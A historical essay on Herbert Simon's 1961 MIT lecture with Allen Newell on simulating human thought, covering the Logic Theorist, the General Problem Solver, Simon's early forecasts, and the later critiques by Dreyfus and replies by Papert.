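# Herbert Simon's 1961 MIT lecture on simulating human thinking, and the debate over machine intelligence

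## What Simon and Newell had built and predicted before the lecture

On 22 March 1961 Herbert A. Simon gave a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) titled "Computer Simulation of Human Thinking and Problem Solving". He had written it with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They claimed that computer programs already did some things that people need thought to do, such as proving theorems and solving puzzles, and did them in roughly the way people do. Simulating human thinking, in this sense, means writing a program that does a task by the same steps as a person, so that researchers can test the program as a theory of how the person does it. Writers on artificial intelligence often quote a few forecasts Simon made in these first years of the field, that machines would win the world chess championship or do any human job by a given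 date, but he made them on other occasions.

Simon gave his lecture in March 1961 as part of "Management and the Computer of the Future", a series that MIT's School of Industrial Management held to mark the institute's centenary. A grant from IBM helped to pay for it, and the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1961) printed the programme. The school had asked eight speakers to consider what computers could and could not do in activities related to management, and several interpreted the topic broadly. Alan Perlis spoke on computers in education, Jay Forrester on managerial decisions as a feedback system, John Kemeny on the library of the year 2000, and the novelist C. P. Snow on scientists and decision making. George W. Brown spoke on programs for describing complex processes, Nicholas Metropolis on the design of computers, and John Pierce on the tasks that computers do better. Simon's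 lecture was the third. Sidney S. Alexander of the School of Industrial Management presided, and the discussants were George A. Miller, a psychologist from Harvard, and Marvin Minsky, then in MIT's mathematics department and already a leading figure in artificial intelligence.

The lecture exists in two printed versions. *Computers and Automation* ran a long text in its April 1961 issue, under both Simon's and Newell's names, with a note that it was "based on a portion of a talk". That text contains no dated forecast. *Management and the Computer of the Future*, which Martin Greenberger edited for MIT Press and Wiley (1962), is the fuller record and includes the whole lecture series and the discussions. MIT Press reissued the book in 1965 as *Computers and the World of the Future*, so citations to either title refer to the same lectures.

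### Symbols, heuristics and the Logic Theorist

Simon was associate dean of the business school at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and he had come to computers from the study of organizations. His best-known idea at the time was that people seldom have the information or the time to find the best option, so they look until they find one that is good enough. Newell was more interested in formal languages and notation. As a student he had taken courses from George Pólya, a mathematician who taught rules of thumb for working on mathematical problems, though the early papers on the programs do not mention Pólya. The third member of the group, J. C. Shaw, worked with Newell at RAND.

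The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, trace the decisive step to the summer of 1954, when Simon learned to program an IBM 701 and began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. They conclude that a new tool, rather than new data, suggested the theory. Simon read their account and largely agreed, but replied that many engineers had computers, and that the people who first used them in this way were already trying to describe how decision makers process information. They had been doing so in the organization studies at Carnegie and in a large experiment at RAND on an Air Force early warning station. He accepted that Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, had independently had the idea of modelling symbolic processes, but recalled that they took formal logic as their model and had "no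 glimpse of heuristic search".

Two terms in that remark need explaining, since nearly everything in the lecture rests on them.

Symbol manipulation means storing, comparing and changing structures that stand for things. A pattern in a computer's memory can stand for a chess piece or the word "implies" just as well as for a number. This was hard to put into practice in the 1950s because the programming methods of the day suited arithmetic, where the programmer knows in advance how much space each number needs. A logical formula can be any length and can contain other formulas. Newell and his colleagues solved this problem by storing everything as lists whose items could themselves be lists. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, Pamela McCorduck credits their language IPL-V with setting this pattern for non-mathematical problems, before McCarthy's more elegant Lisp replaced it.

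A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search but does not guarantee a solution. Most interesting problems have too many possible moves for anyone to try them all. A chess player who considers only moves that protect a threatened piece will sometimes miss the best move, but will choose a move in a reasonable time.

The group applied both ideas in its first major program, the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One early theorem states that if a proposition implies its own negation, the proposition is false: (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The proof starts from the axiom (p ∨ p) → p, "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. The book defines "a implies b" as "not-a or b", so the expression in brackets can be rewritten as p → ¬p,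 which completes the proof. These steps are trivial to check but harder to find, since one could start from any axiom and replace p with any formula.

The Logic Theorist therefore worked largely backwards from the formula it had to prove. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that a suitable substitution would turn into that formula. If it found none, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and tried to prove A instead. It could also build a chain, proving that a implies c by finding a theorem that a implies some b and then trying to prove that b implies c. Both moves replace one problem with another that may be easier, and the new problem may need the same treatment. To choose which theorems to try, the program compared them with the current formula and favored those that resembled it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe the general principle as comparing the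 present state with the goal and choosing steps that reduce the difference. Simon and Newell built their next program, the General Problem Solver, around that principle, and the program became the main example of the 1961 lecture.

By 1957 the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the 52 *Principia* theorems that its makers gave it. The figure comes from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a hostile critic of the field. Dreyfus thought it significant that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in under five minutes. The comparison certainly counts against the Logic Theorist as a way of proving theorems, but it matters much less if the aim is to learn how people find proofs, because people do not work as Wang's program did and also fail on some of the problems.

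That second aim was explicit by 1958, when Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory of problem solving should predict how a solver performs on given tasks and explain which processes the solver uses. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that the "subject" of the experiments in that paper was the Logic Theorist itself. The group even named the program as co-author of a paper submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it.

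### The speech of November 1957

Simon first predicted what would follow from this work in a speech on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He delivered it alone, but the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), describes the content as the work of both men.

Simon began the speech, which the blog Conversable Economist excerpts at length, with the limits of operations research, the use of mathematics to run organizations. He called a problem well-structured if people can state it explicitly and in numbers, then solve it with known and feasible techniques. All other problems are ill-structured. A problem may be ill-structured because its solution consists of words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, or because the goal is vague, as when someone judges a school system. Most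 practical problems also have no workable algorithm. Operations research had therefore been more useful to the production-scheduling clerk than to the vice-president. Simon said this was about to change because researchers now had "the elements of a theory of heuristic" problem solving, as opposed to the algorithmic kind, and could use it both to understand people and to program machines.

Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". He cited a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs, and the group was also using it to predict how people behave when they look for proofs. Elsewhere, one computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer and another played a fair game of checkers. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in what Simon believed was Palestrina's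 counterpoint, and a judge he trusted found it aesthetically interesting. Several machines could play rudimentary chess. According to Dreyfus's history of the subject, a program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a reduced board in 1956, and Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board in 1957.

On this basis Simon made four predictions, each for the next ten years, which puts the deadline in November 1967:

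1. A digital computer "will be the world's chess champion", except if the rules keep it out of the competition.
2. A digital computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology "will take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

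Scoring these predictions depends on their exact wording. The theorem has to be important as well as new, and the machine has to discover it as well as prove it. The music has to satisfy critics, and the chess prediction has an escape clause. Conversable Economist cuts the fourth prediction off at "qualitative statements", so almost any psychological theory would satisfy it. Dreyfus, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein, give it in full. Simon predicted that psychologists would state most of their theories as programs or in terms of how programs behave, which is a forecast about psychology and not directly about what machines can do.

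Simon also made a larger claim in the speech, that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". He said their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no number of years for this, so it does not belong with the other four predictions.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print the following year that it was irresponsible to apply such words to machines without carefully explaining what they meant. Simon and Newell answered, in a reply that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, that no special explanation was needed because they meant exactly what people mean when they apply the words to human behaviour. In the email exchange *Citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), the computer scientist William Rapaport asked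 Simon for a printed source. Simon pointed to the 1958 article and added that the four predictions "had nothing to do with the Turing Test", Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for testing whether a machine could pass for human in conversation.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also famously predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Sources give the same wording but different years. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the prediction to 1965, which would set the deadline at 1985. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many early predictions against the original texts in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, dates it to 1960.

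Simon almost certainly published the forecast in 1960 rather than 1965. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Simon apologizes for not having time to report his analysis in detail, which suggests that the text began as a lecture. His 1960 book, *The New Science of Management Decision*, was published in the Ford Distinguished Lectures series. The later date probably comes from *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, a 1965 book with much the same contents. The reading list in *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* treats the two titles as alternative names for one work. If the 1960 date is right, Simon had published the forecast before he spoke at MIT, and its deadline was 1980.

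The sentence is usually quoted without its context, a discussion of jobs. Simon was explaining how people and machines would divide work according to the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which each side does the tasks where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. He expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of non-routine problem solving, and services that require face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting machines with general human-level intelligence.

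That seems too generous, because comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines are better at everything, and Simon knew it. In another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he wrote that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster than both. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Richard Langlois (2002), examines the essay at length. The passage about jobs therefore limits what Simon expected employers to do with the machines, not what he expected the machines to be able to do. The sentence that gives the date begins with the word "technologically".

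The essay on the corporation also sets deadlines, and they are, if anything, bolder. Its editors had asked Simon to describe the company of 1985. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". Over the same period he expected psychologists to arrive at a well-tested theory of human thinking and of how it interacts with emotions, attitudes and values. Perhaps the oddest part to a modern reader is that he expected machines to match the human brain before the eyes, hands and legs. He said it would be surprising if machines had not matched the brain's problem solving within a decade, but he thought the rest was much further off.

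## The lecture's argument that a program can be a theory of thinking

By March 1961, according to the text that *Computers and Automation* printed, Simon thought it was "no longer necessary to argue" that computers could simulate human thinking, since researchers had already written and tested a dozen or more programs that did so. His list included the kinds of program he had cited in 1957, such as those for chess, music and motor design, as well as programs that proved theorems in geometry, balanced assembly lines, memorized nonsense syllables, formed concepts and learned to read. He wanted to move on to what people had learned about thinking from these programs.

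The list is less uniform than Simon made it sound. Some of the work on it belongs to artificial intelligence, which in 1961 meant making machines do intelligent tasks well, whether or not they work as people do. A program can design excellent motors without working the way an engineer does. Simon knew the difference, because in his first note he recommends a recent survey by Minsky but warns that it emphasizes artificial intelligence rather than the simulation of human thought.

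He then made three assertions, and said that existing programs validated them all:

1. Computers are general devices for manipulating symbols, whether or not the symbols are numbers.
2. Programs that manipulate non-numerical symbols can do tasks that require thinking and learning in people.
3. Such programs are theories of the corresponding human processes "in a completely literal sense", and researchers can test them, for example by giving a program and a person the same task and comparing what each does.

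The Logic Theorist was enough to support the first two claims. The third is central to the lecture, but it does not follow from the others, since Hao Wang's program also proved theorems, but not as people do. A contrast shows what Simon meant by "literal". A psychologist's statement that people solve problems by breaking them into parts is hard to refute, whereas a program has to specify which part comes first and what happens when the solver gets stuck. Running the program produces a trace, a step-by-step record of what it did. A person who thinks aloud while solving the same problem produces a protocol, the recorded words. If the trace and the protocol differ, the theory is wrong about that person at that point.

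### How the General Problem Solver works

Simon, Newell and Shaw had built the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Simon told his audience that it would not solve all problems, or even try to. It was general because it accepted any problem stated in a certain, fairly broad form, and because its methods made no reference to the subject matter. He believed that intelligent college students fall back on these same methods when they have no special technique for a problem.

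A problem in this form has objects, which describe situations: the present one, the desired one and any in between. It also has differences between pairs of objects, and operators, which are actions that change one situation into another. GPS works by setting itself goals of three types, each with its own method:

1. **Transform object *a* into object *b*.** Find a difference *d* between them and set the goal of reducing it. If that succeeds, look for another difference and repeat.
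2. **Reduce difference *d* between *a* and *b*.** Recall an operator *q* that is relevant to differences of this type and set the goal of applying it to *a*. If that succeeds, go back to the transform goal.
3. **Apply operator *q* to *a*.** Compare *a* with the conditions that *q* requires. If *a* does not meet them, set the goal of transforming *a* into an object *a′* that does. Then apply *q* and return to the difference goal with the result.

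The third method can call the first, so a goal can generate subgoals, which can generate subgoals of their own, to any depth. Simon called the whole procedure "ends-means analysis", though it is now usually called means-ends analysis.

The program's technical manual, Newell's (1963) *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses the example of turning R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R. In a successful run, GPS can start by comparing the two expressions and finding R on the wrong side. It then applies a rule relevant to differences of position, which swaps the two sides of an "and", and gets (¬P → Q) ∧ R. GPS returns to the transform goal, compares again, and finds an arrow where there should be an "or". The rule that rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B" removes the arrow and gives (P ∨ Q) ∧ R. Only P and Q are still in the wrong order, and a rule that swaps the two sides of an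 "or" produces the target expression.

Much of the skill here lies in recalling the right operator. GPS looks it up in a table that lists the operators relevant to each difference. In the version Newell describes, the programmers supplied this table and the rules of the subject, and ranked the differences by difficulty or importance. Newell gives the approximate size of each part in words, the units of the computer's memory: 4,700 for the general core, 2,100 for the material on logic and 900 for the material on one simple puzzle. So the core was separate from the subject matter, as Simon claimed, but it could do nothing until someone who understood both the subject and the program had written the rest.

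Simon also mentioned planning, a method the group was still adding to GPS and thought necessary to explain the brighter students' behavior. The solver replaces the objects, differences and operators with vaguer descriptions, solves the vague problem, and uses the steps as a plan for the real one. He gave the example of proving that cos²x + sin²x = tan x cot x. With the detail left out, the task is to get from "an expression containing cos and sin" to "an expression containing tan and cot". The plan is to eliminate cosine and sine, then introduce tangent and cotangent. This works because both sides equal 1, so a proof can reduce the left side to 1 and then rewrite 1 as tan x cot x. The example was hypothetical. Almost two years later, Newell wrote that the group had simulated such trigonometric problems by hand in detail but had not yet run them on GPS.

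### The missionaries and the cannibals

Simon introduced GPS to his audience with a puzzle that some of them had just watched a young woman solve in a CBS program about MIT's centenary. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. All six can paddle. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank.

In GPS's terms, the six people are on one bank, the goal is to get them to the other, and the difference is one of location. Experience shows that boats reduce differences of location on water. Simon did not list the crossings, but they matter because means-ends analysis runs into trouble halfway through them. *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, by the computer scientist Saul Amarel, gives one of the four shortest solutions, which takes 11 crossings. In the table, M stands for a missionary and C for a cannibal.

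| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | CC | MMM C | CC |
| 2, back | C | MMM CC | C |
| 3, over | CC | MMM | CCC |
| 4, back | C | MMM C | CC |
| 5, over | MM | M C | MM CC |
| 6, back | M C | MM CC | M C |
| 7, over | MM | CC | MMM C |
| 8, back | C | CCC | MMM |
| 9, over | CC | C | MMM CC |
| 10, back | C | CC | MMM C |
| 11, over | CC | nobody | MMM CCC |

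A solver that only made moves that reduced the number of people on the near bank would stop after the first crossing, since every return trip increases that number. GPS can continue because its operator "take two people over" requires the boat to be on the near bank, and if the boat is elsewhere, GPS can set the subgoal of bringing it back. The simplest way is for one person to paddle it back, which is enough for crossings 2, 4, 8 and 10.

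The obvious measure of progress, the number of people on the far bank, fails at the sixth crossing. Two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank, with one of each on the near bank. If one missionary paddles back alone, the cannibals outnumber the missionary left on the far bank. If one cannibal does, the cannibals outnumber the missionary on the near bank. Sending two cannibals would make that worse, and sending two missionaries would undo the fifth crossing. The only move left is for one missionary and one cannibal to return together. This puts four people on the near bank, as many as before the fifth crossing, so the round trip has not increased the number across.

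GPS did solve the puzzle. Simon said this took "some reorganization of the program" but no new types of goal or method. In one version that Newell describes, a special top-level routine made each move, checked it against the rules and took it back if it broke them. After every legal move to a new position, the routine set a fresh goal of getting from there to the end. GPS could also attempt the same goal repeatedly, trying something different each time. Based on that description, the program probably got past the sixth crossing by elimination, rejecting the single paddlers and then working through the pairs. If so, comparing ends with means contributed little to solving the hard step.

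Solving the puzzle is a minor feat in any case. The six people and the boat can get into only 16 arrangements without breaking the rules, and Amarel points out that a computer can easily try every sequence of moves without heuristics. But Simon was offering a theory of how people think, and the awkward step partly supports it. Amarel calls the sixth move a "stumbling block" for human solvers, who run short of memory and tend to ignore moves that look bad by some crude measure of progress. Someone relying on means-ends analysis would get stuck at the same move.

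Later experiments gave the idea some support. *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977) reports results for four versions of the puzzle that had the same structure but different stories. The story made no difference to the number of legal moves people needed, much as Simon would have expected, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they tried. A model that combined means-ends heuristics with assumptions about memory and a process for detecting illegal moves accounted for both results.

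### The evidence from people thinking aloud

As a theory, GPS was limited to the claim that college students solve problems like these by means-ends analysis. Simon claimed that the observable part of a student's behaviour, the steps and the spoken comments, would be substantially the same as the program's. He did not claim that students use means-ends analysis consciously, since many of the steps never reach awareness, or that the process looks orderly from outside.

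He gave two reasons for thinking so. First, the group had tape-recorded students solving problems in the laboratory and found no sign in the protocols of processes quite different from those in GPS. He added that this "may mean only that we don't know how to look for them". Second, when the group compared a GPS trace with the protocol of a student working on the same problem, the two often followed the same path for up to several minutes. The program and the student picked out the same features of the expressions, set up the same subgoals, applied the same operators and reached the same dead ends.

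The blind alleys are the strongest part of this evidence, because two solvers who reach a correct proof will share the steps it requires, but nothing in the problem requires them to make the same mistake. The support is still weaker than it first appears. Simon did not say how many students took part, what he meant by "often", or how well any rival program would have matched the same protocols. He referred readers to Newell and Simon's chapter *The Simulation of Human Thought* (1961) for the protocol work. Some of the traces were also hand simulations, in which a person rather than a computer worked through the program's rules and may have added a little common sense without noticing.

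Newell's manual lists several alternative routines for comparing logical expressions, which the group had written in "attempts to fit GPS to different protocols". This is legitimate, since students differ and a theory of one student need not describe another. But a program adjusted to fit a protocol would be expected to match it. Predicting what a new student will do is a harder test, and Simon did not say how many of his matches were predictions of this kind.

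Fitting the program to people's behavior could also reveal how they thought. When the group compared GPS with people on the river puzzle, they found that the people, who were moving physical pieces across a drawing of the river, often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one just before it. In the logic problems, the earlier expressions stayed on the blackboard, and students went back to them. Newell therefore wrote the special routine for the puzzle so that only the current position counted. People also tended to check the rules on the near bank and on the bank the boat was heading for. On a return trip those are the same bank, so they could overlook a massacre on the other one. Newell built this weakness into the program as an option, to model how people solved the puzzle rather than to solve it better.

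Simon said that more tests of the same kind would still not show much about GPS as a general theory of thinking, because other tasks might reveal processes that the program lacked. He took some encouragement from problems that the group had not considered when it designed GPS, such as the river puzzle, which Thomas Wolf of CBS had suggested. Algebra, trigonometry and certain learning tasks also seemed to need no new basic methods. But he conceded that these were all within "a fairly limited range of formal problem-solving situations". The version in Newell's manual had the complete material for only two subjects, logic and the river puzzle.

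### A child learning to speak

To see how widely the theory might apply, Simon picked the task of learning to talk as an infant, which was as unlike a student's logic exercise as any he could find. The infant is not solving a problem in any ordinary sense and cannot describe what it is doing.

Simon began with a child who will fetch a ball on hearing the word "ball" but has never said it. The child must already have what he called a perceptual symbol, something in its brain that represents the sound of the word. To say the word, the child also needs a motor symbol, a stored program for moving the muscles of speech. The two symbols do not resemble each other. The sound "ball" does not show the child how to move its tongue and lips, so the child seems to face a blind search through an enormous number of possible mouth movements.

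A child learning a word by imitation can compare the sound it has just made with the sound it remembers, though it cannot compare a sound with a muscle program. It can then change the program and try again. Simon pointed out that this cannot fully explain how children learn to pronounce words, since the three-hundredth word would then be as hard as the first. His explanation was that children correct the parts of a word separately. A child trying to say "dog" can attend to the vowel on one attempt and to the first consonant on another, or just to where the tongue goes.

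Suppose a sound has three features, each with six possible settings. (Simon thought there were probably about half a dozen distinguishable tongue positions.) A child who could tell only that the whole sound was wrong might have to try all 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, while one who could hear which feature was wrong would need at most 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 trials. With ten features, the figures are about 60 million and 60. This holds only if the child can hear the features separately and if correcting one leaves the others alone. Simon argued that speech naturally works largely this way, because a change in one part of the muscle program, such as the rounding of the lips, alters only a few aspects of the sound.

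He then translated the account into the terms of GPS. The sounds are the objects, the changes to the muscle program are the operators, and the child detects differences between its own sound and the adult's and applies operators to reduce them. This leaves open how the child learns which features to attend to and which movements affect them. In GPS, the programmers wrote that knowledge into a table. Simon thought that modest trial and error could fill in the table once the learner had a good set of differences, and that GPS could find a good set by treating the search for one as another problem. The objects of this second problem would be sets of differences, and its operators would add, remove or change members of a set. In a good set, each difference would call for only a few operators and each operator would affect only a few differences. For the full scheme he referred to an earlier paper,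 Newell and Simon's *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959).

Simon acknowledged that nobody had run any of this on a computer, so they could not tell how effective GPS would be at it. He defended the proposal on grounds of parsimony. If one set of processes can describe both a student proving theorems and an infant learning to talk, he argued, psychologists should tentatively assume that the processes are the same before inventing a second set.

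This is weak support by Simon's own standard. He had said that a program is a testable theory because researchers can compare its trace with a person's behaviour, but here there was no program and no trace. The translation into GPS's terms was also easy because those terms are so broad. Almost anything that corrects its own errors, even a thermostat, detects a difference and applies an operator to reduce it. The passage's stronger idea is that children learn sounds feature by feature. Researchers could check this against what children say, and it might be true even if GPS were the wrong account of how they learn. Simon said he had reviewed the literature and believed there was general agreement on the facts he used. He told the audience that if he was mistaken, few people in the country were better equipped to correct him than Professor Miller, whose work he had cited for several of those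 facts.

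## The discussion with Minsky and Miller, and the critics of the 1960s

Greenberger's volume prints the discussion that followed the lecture, but online readers can only search the libraries' digitized copies, not read them. But Minsky and Miller had both recently published their own views on the subject, which they approached from different directions.

### What Minsky and Miller wanted from the programs

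Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the survey that Simon recommended with a warning in his first note, came out two months before the lecture. Minsky wanted to know how to make computers "solve really difficult problems", and he judged methods by how much they helped. He considered a heuristic program successful if it worked well on a variety of problems, even if it failed on some. Removing a blind alley from GPS would improve the program by Minsky's standard, but for Simon it would make the program a worse theory of students if students really do go down that alley.

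The two projects still shared a problem. Minsky pointed out that anyone who can check a proposed solution can in principle find one by trying every possibility. But a complete search of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and of chess about 10¹²⁰. A computer built from every particle in the galaxy would still be too slow for chess. Hill climbing is a simple way to shorten a search. The machine makes small changes and keeps those that raise its score, but it can get stuck on a minor peak, where no small change helps even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Minsky thought that on hard problems it was usually more difficult to find any peak at all, because most small changes do nothing and a few change everything, so the machine wanders without a rising score to guide it.

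He therefore doubted that any single simple mechanism would make an efficient general problem solver. He expected a hierarchy of different methods, and a machine with several methods has to recognize what kind of problem it faces before it can choose one. Learning would let it use past experience, but only if it could recognize which old cases a new one resembled. Planning would replace the original search with a much smaller one. For a broad range of problems, the machine would also have to build models of its surroundings. In GPS, the programmers provided the knowledge needed for this recognition in a table of differences and operators. Much of the argument about GPS over the next few years was about who or what could supply that knowledge.

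Minsky was modest about existing programs, which proved undistinguished theorems and occasionally beat their designers at games. He still thought intelligent machines would strongly influence the coming era and "quite possibly" dominate it, though he gave no date.

Miller's views were closer to Simon's. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), he, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a loop of testing and acting, rather than the reflex, as the basic unit of behavior. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head sticks up, hits it if it does, checks again, and stops when it is flush. Loops can contain other loops, as when each blow consists of raising the hammer and bringing it down. Miller and his coauthors called the whole hierarchy a plan and compared it to a computer program, so Miller hardly needed persuading that programs were a promising language for psychology. But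 the loop is much less specific than GPS. It leaves open what people test for and what they do next, which a running program has to spell out, so it is harder to refute.

### GPS after the lecture

In December 1962 Newell wrote a RAND report on problems in organizing the group's programs, especially GPS. Dreyfus quotes the report several times and calls it unusually candid for the field. Newell admitted that most of the problems were "unsolved to some extent", either because they had no solution at all or because the existing solutions were unsatisfactory. He described how a programmer assumes that something is fixed to get on with the work, until "the concealed limitation finally shows itself". The river puzzle seems to be an example, since GPS could solve it only after Newell added a special routine at the top.

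Newell also suspected that the computers of the time led programmers into a bad habit. The machines did one thing after another, so programmers tended to imagine separate processes, each waiting its turn. He thought it "a peculiar intelligence" that could show its powers only in a fixed pattern. He proposed better programs, perhaps with parallel processes, and did not conclude that the approach was wrong.

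The broadest trial of GPS was in a 1969 book by George Ernst and Newell on the program's generality. They tried a revised version on eleven kinds of task, including the river puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, measuring water with jugs, and parsing sentences. It handled most of them, which is good evidence for Simon's claim at MIT that its methods did not depend on the subject matter. But all the tasks were small, and for each one people still had to supply the objects, the operators and a ranked set of differences, which is often a good part of the thinking needed to solve a puzzle.

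### Had the field stalled?

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. According to Brey (2001), his students told him that computers were making the theories of knowledge he taught obsolete, and that Minsky's laboratory was on its way to building a machine that could know and perceive. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, which then hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Hubert gave an informal talk there in August 1964 and turned it into the paper of December 1965, whose title compares the field to alchemy.

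Dreyfus saw the same pattern in four areas: a dramatic early success, then unexpected difficulties.

- **Games.** Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960, in 35 moves.
- **Problem solving.** GPS solved the river puzzle, and then came Newell's list of unsolved problems. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program for proving theorems in geometry, suggested in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They were not.
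- **Translation.** Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years and had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.
- **Pattern recognition.** Programs could read hand-sent Morse code and some hand-printed letters, but they mostly relied on features that people had chosen for them.

He compared researchers who described all this as progress toward human intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is on his way to the moon.

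Many agreed that there was a long way to go. Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that a "colossal job" remained. Dreyfus went further and argued that digital computers were probably near the limit of what they could do.

Seymour Papert (1968), a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He objected that Dreyfus saw early success and then nothing because he had drawn most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of the earliest work. The programs in it were also small, requiring far less effort than a new programming language would, and some had played so few games that they were probably still full of bugs. Papert compared the field to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole airplanes, while later engineers worked on specialized problems and might be unable to build an airplane at all.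 An outsider could easily mistake that change for stagnation.

The complaint about the sample is fair. The analogy with aviation is less useful, because researchers in a field that had stalled could make it too. Papert had better evidence in a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which he said played creditable tournament chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While a later paper by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for artificial intelligence researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's 1965 words as the only comment, and Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

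Dreyfus had a point about the sentence, but the game still damaged his argument. He had classed chess among the problems that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and checkers among those they could handle well. His explanation was that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert replied that this was arithmetically absurd. Even with only five legal moves per position (the true average is nearer seven), there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. Dreyfus may have meant only that some lines of forced captures run that long, but chess has long forced lines too. Samuel's program played checkers well without any search close to this exhaustive, so its success did not show that checkers was a different kind of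 problem.

### Abilities that Dreyfus thought no program could have

Dreyfus traced the four disappointments to three human abilities that he thought digital computers lacked. He called one fringe consciousness, meaning awareness of things that a person is not attending to. His best example comes from a protocol that Newell and Simon had published, in which a chess player begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". Only then does the player start to work through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves said that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the weak piece by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that the whole board had somehow drawn the player's attention to one spot. He asked why, if a fast unconscious search had found the piece, the player would then switch to a slow conscious one.

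Papert answered that a chess program does look at every piece, quickly, and uses a separate routine to pick out plausible moves before it examines any of them in depth. He loosely compared that routine to the player's first survey of the board. He also distrusted introspection as a guide to mechanism, since seeing a clear blue sky does not reveal that the retina is made up of separate cells. His reply is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot play chess, but it does not explain how the player noticed the piece.

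The ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental is more relevant to the lecture. GPS's planning method leaves out inessential detail, but Dreyfus noticed that Newell, Shaw and Simon had already sorted the twelve operators of their logic problems into eight essential and four inessential ones. In his view, the insight lay in that sorting, which the researchers had done for the program. He also cited a remark by Minsky in Greenberger's volume that Simon's group wanted to give the program the problem of improving its own operation. Dreyfus thought this would lead to an infinite regress, because a program that sorts the essential from the inessential needs a criterion for what is essential, which another program must supply, and so on.

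The regress is not inevitable. The test Simon had proposed at MIT for a good set of differences requires no knowledge of the subject, so a program could apply it to any problem without a higher-level program. But something still has to supply the candidate differences. Papert argued instead that people recognize what is essential only as far as they have the relevant knowledge. He asked whether a program played bad chess because it was a computer or because it was an ignorant computer, a question that the failures Dreyfus had collected could not settle.

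Dreyfus's third ability was ambiguity tolerance, which lets people make a meaning only as precise as the occasion requires. He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher who had turned pessimistic. When a child has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it, readers know at once that "The box was in the pen" refers to a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine all such knowledge. Dreyfus added that the context that fixes each word's meaning is also made of words, so a machine that had to make every meaning definite would face a circular task.

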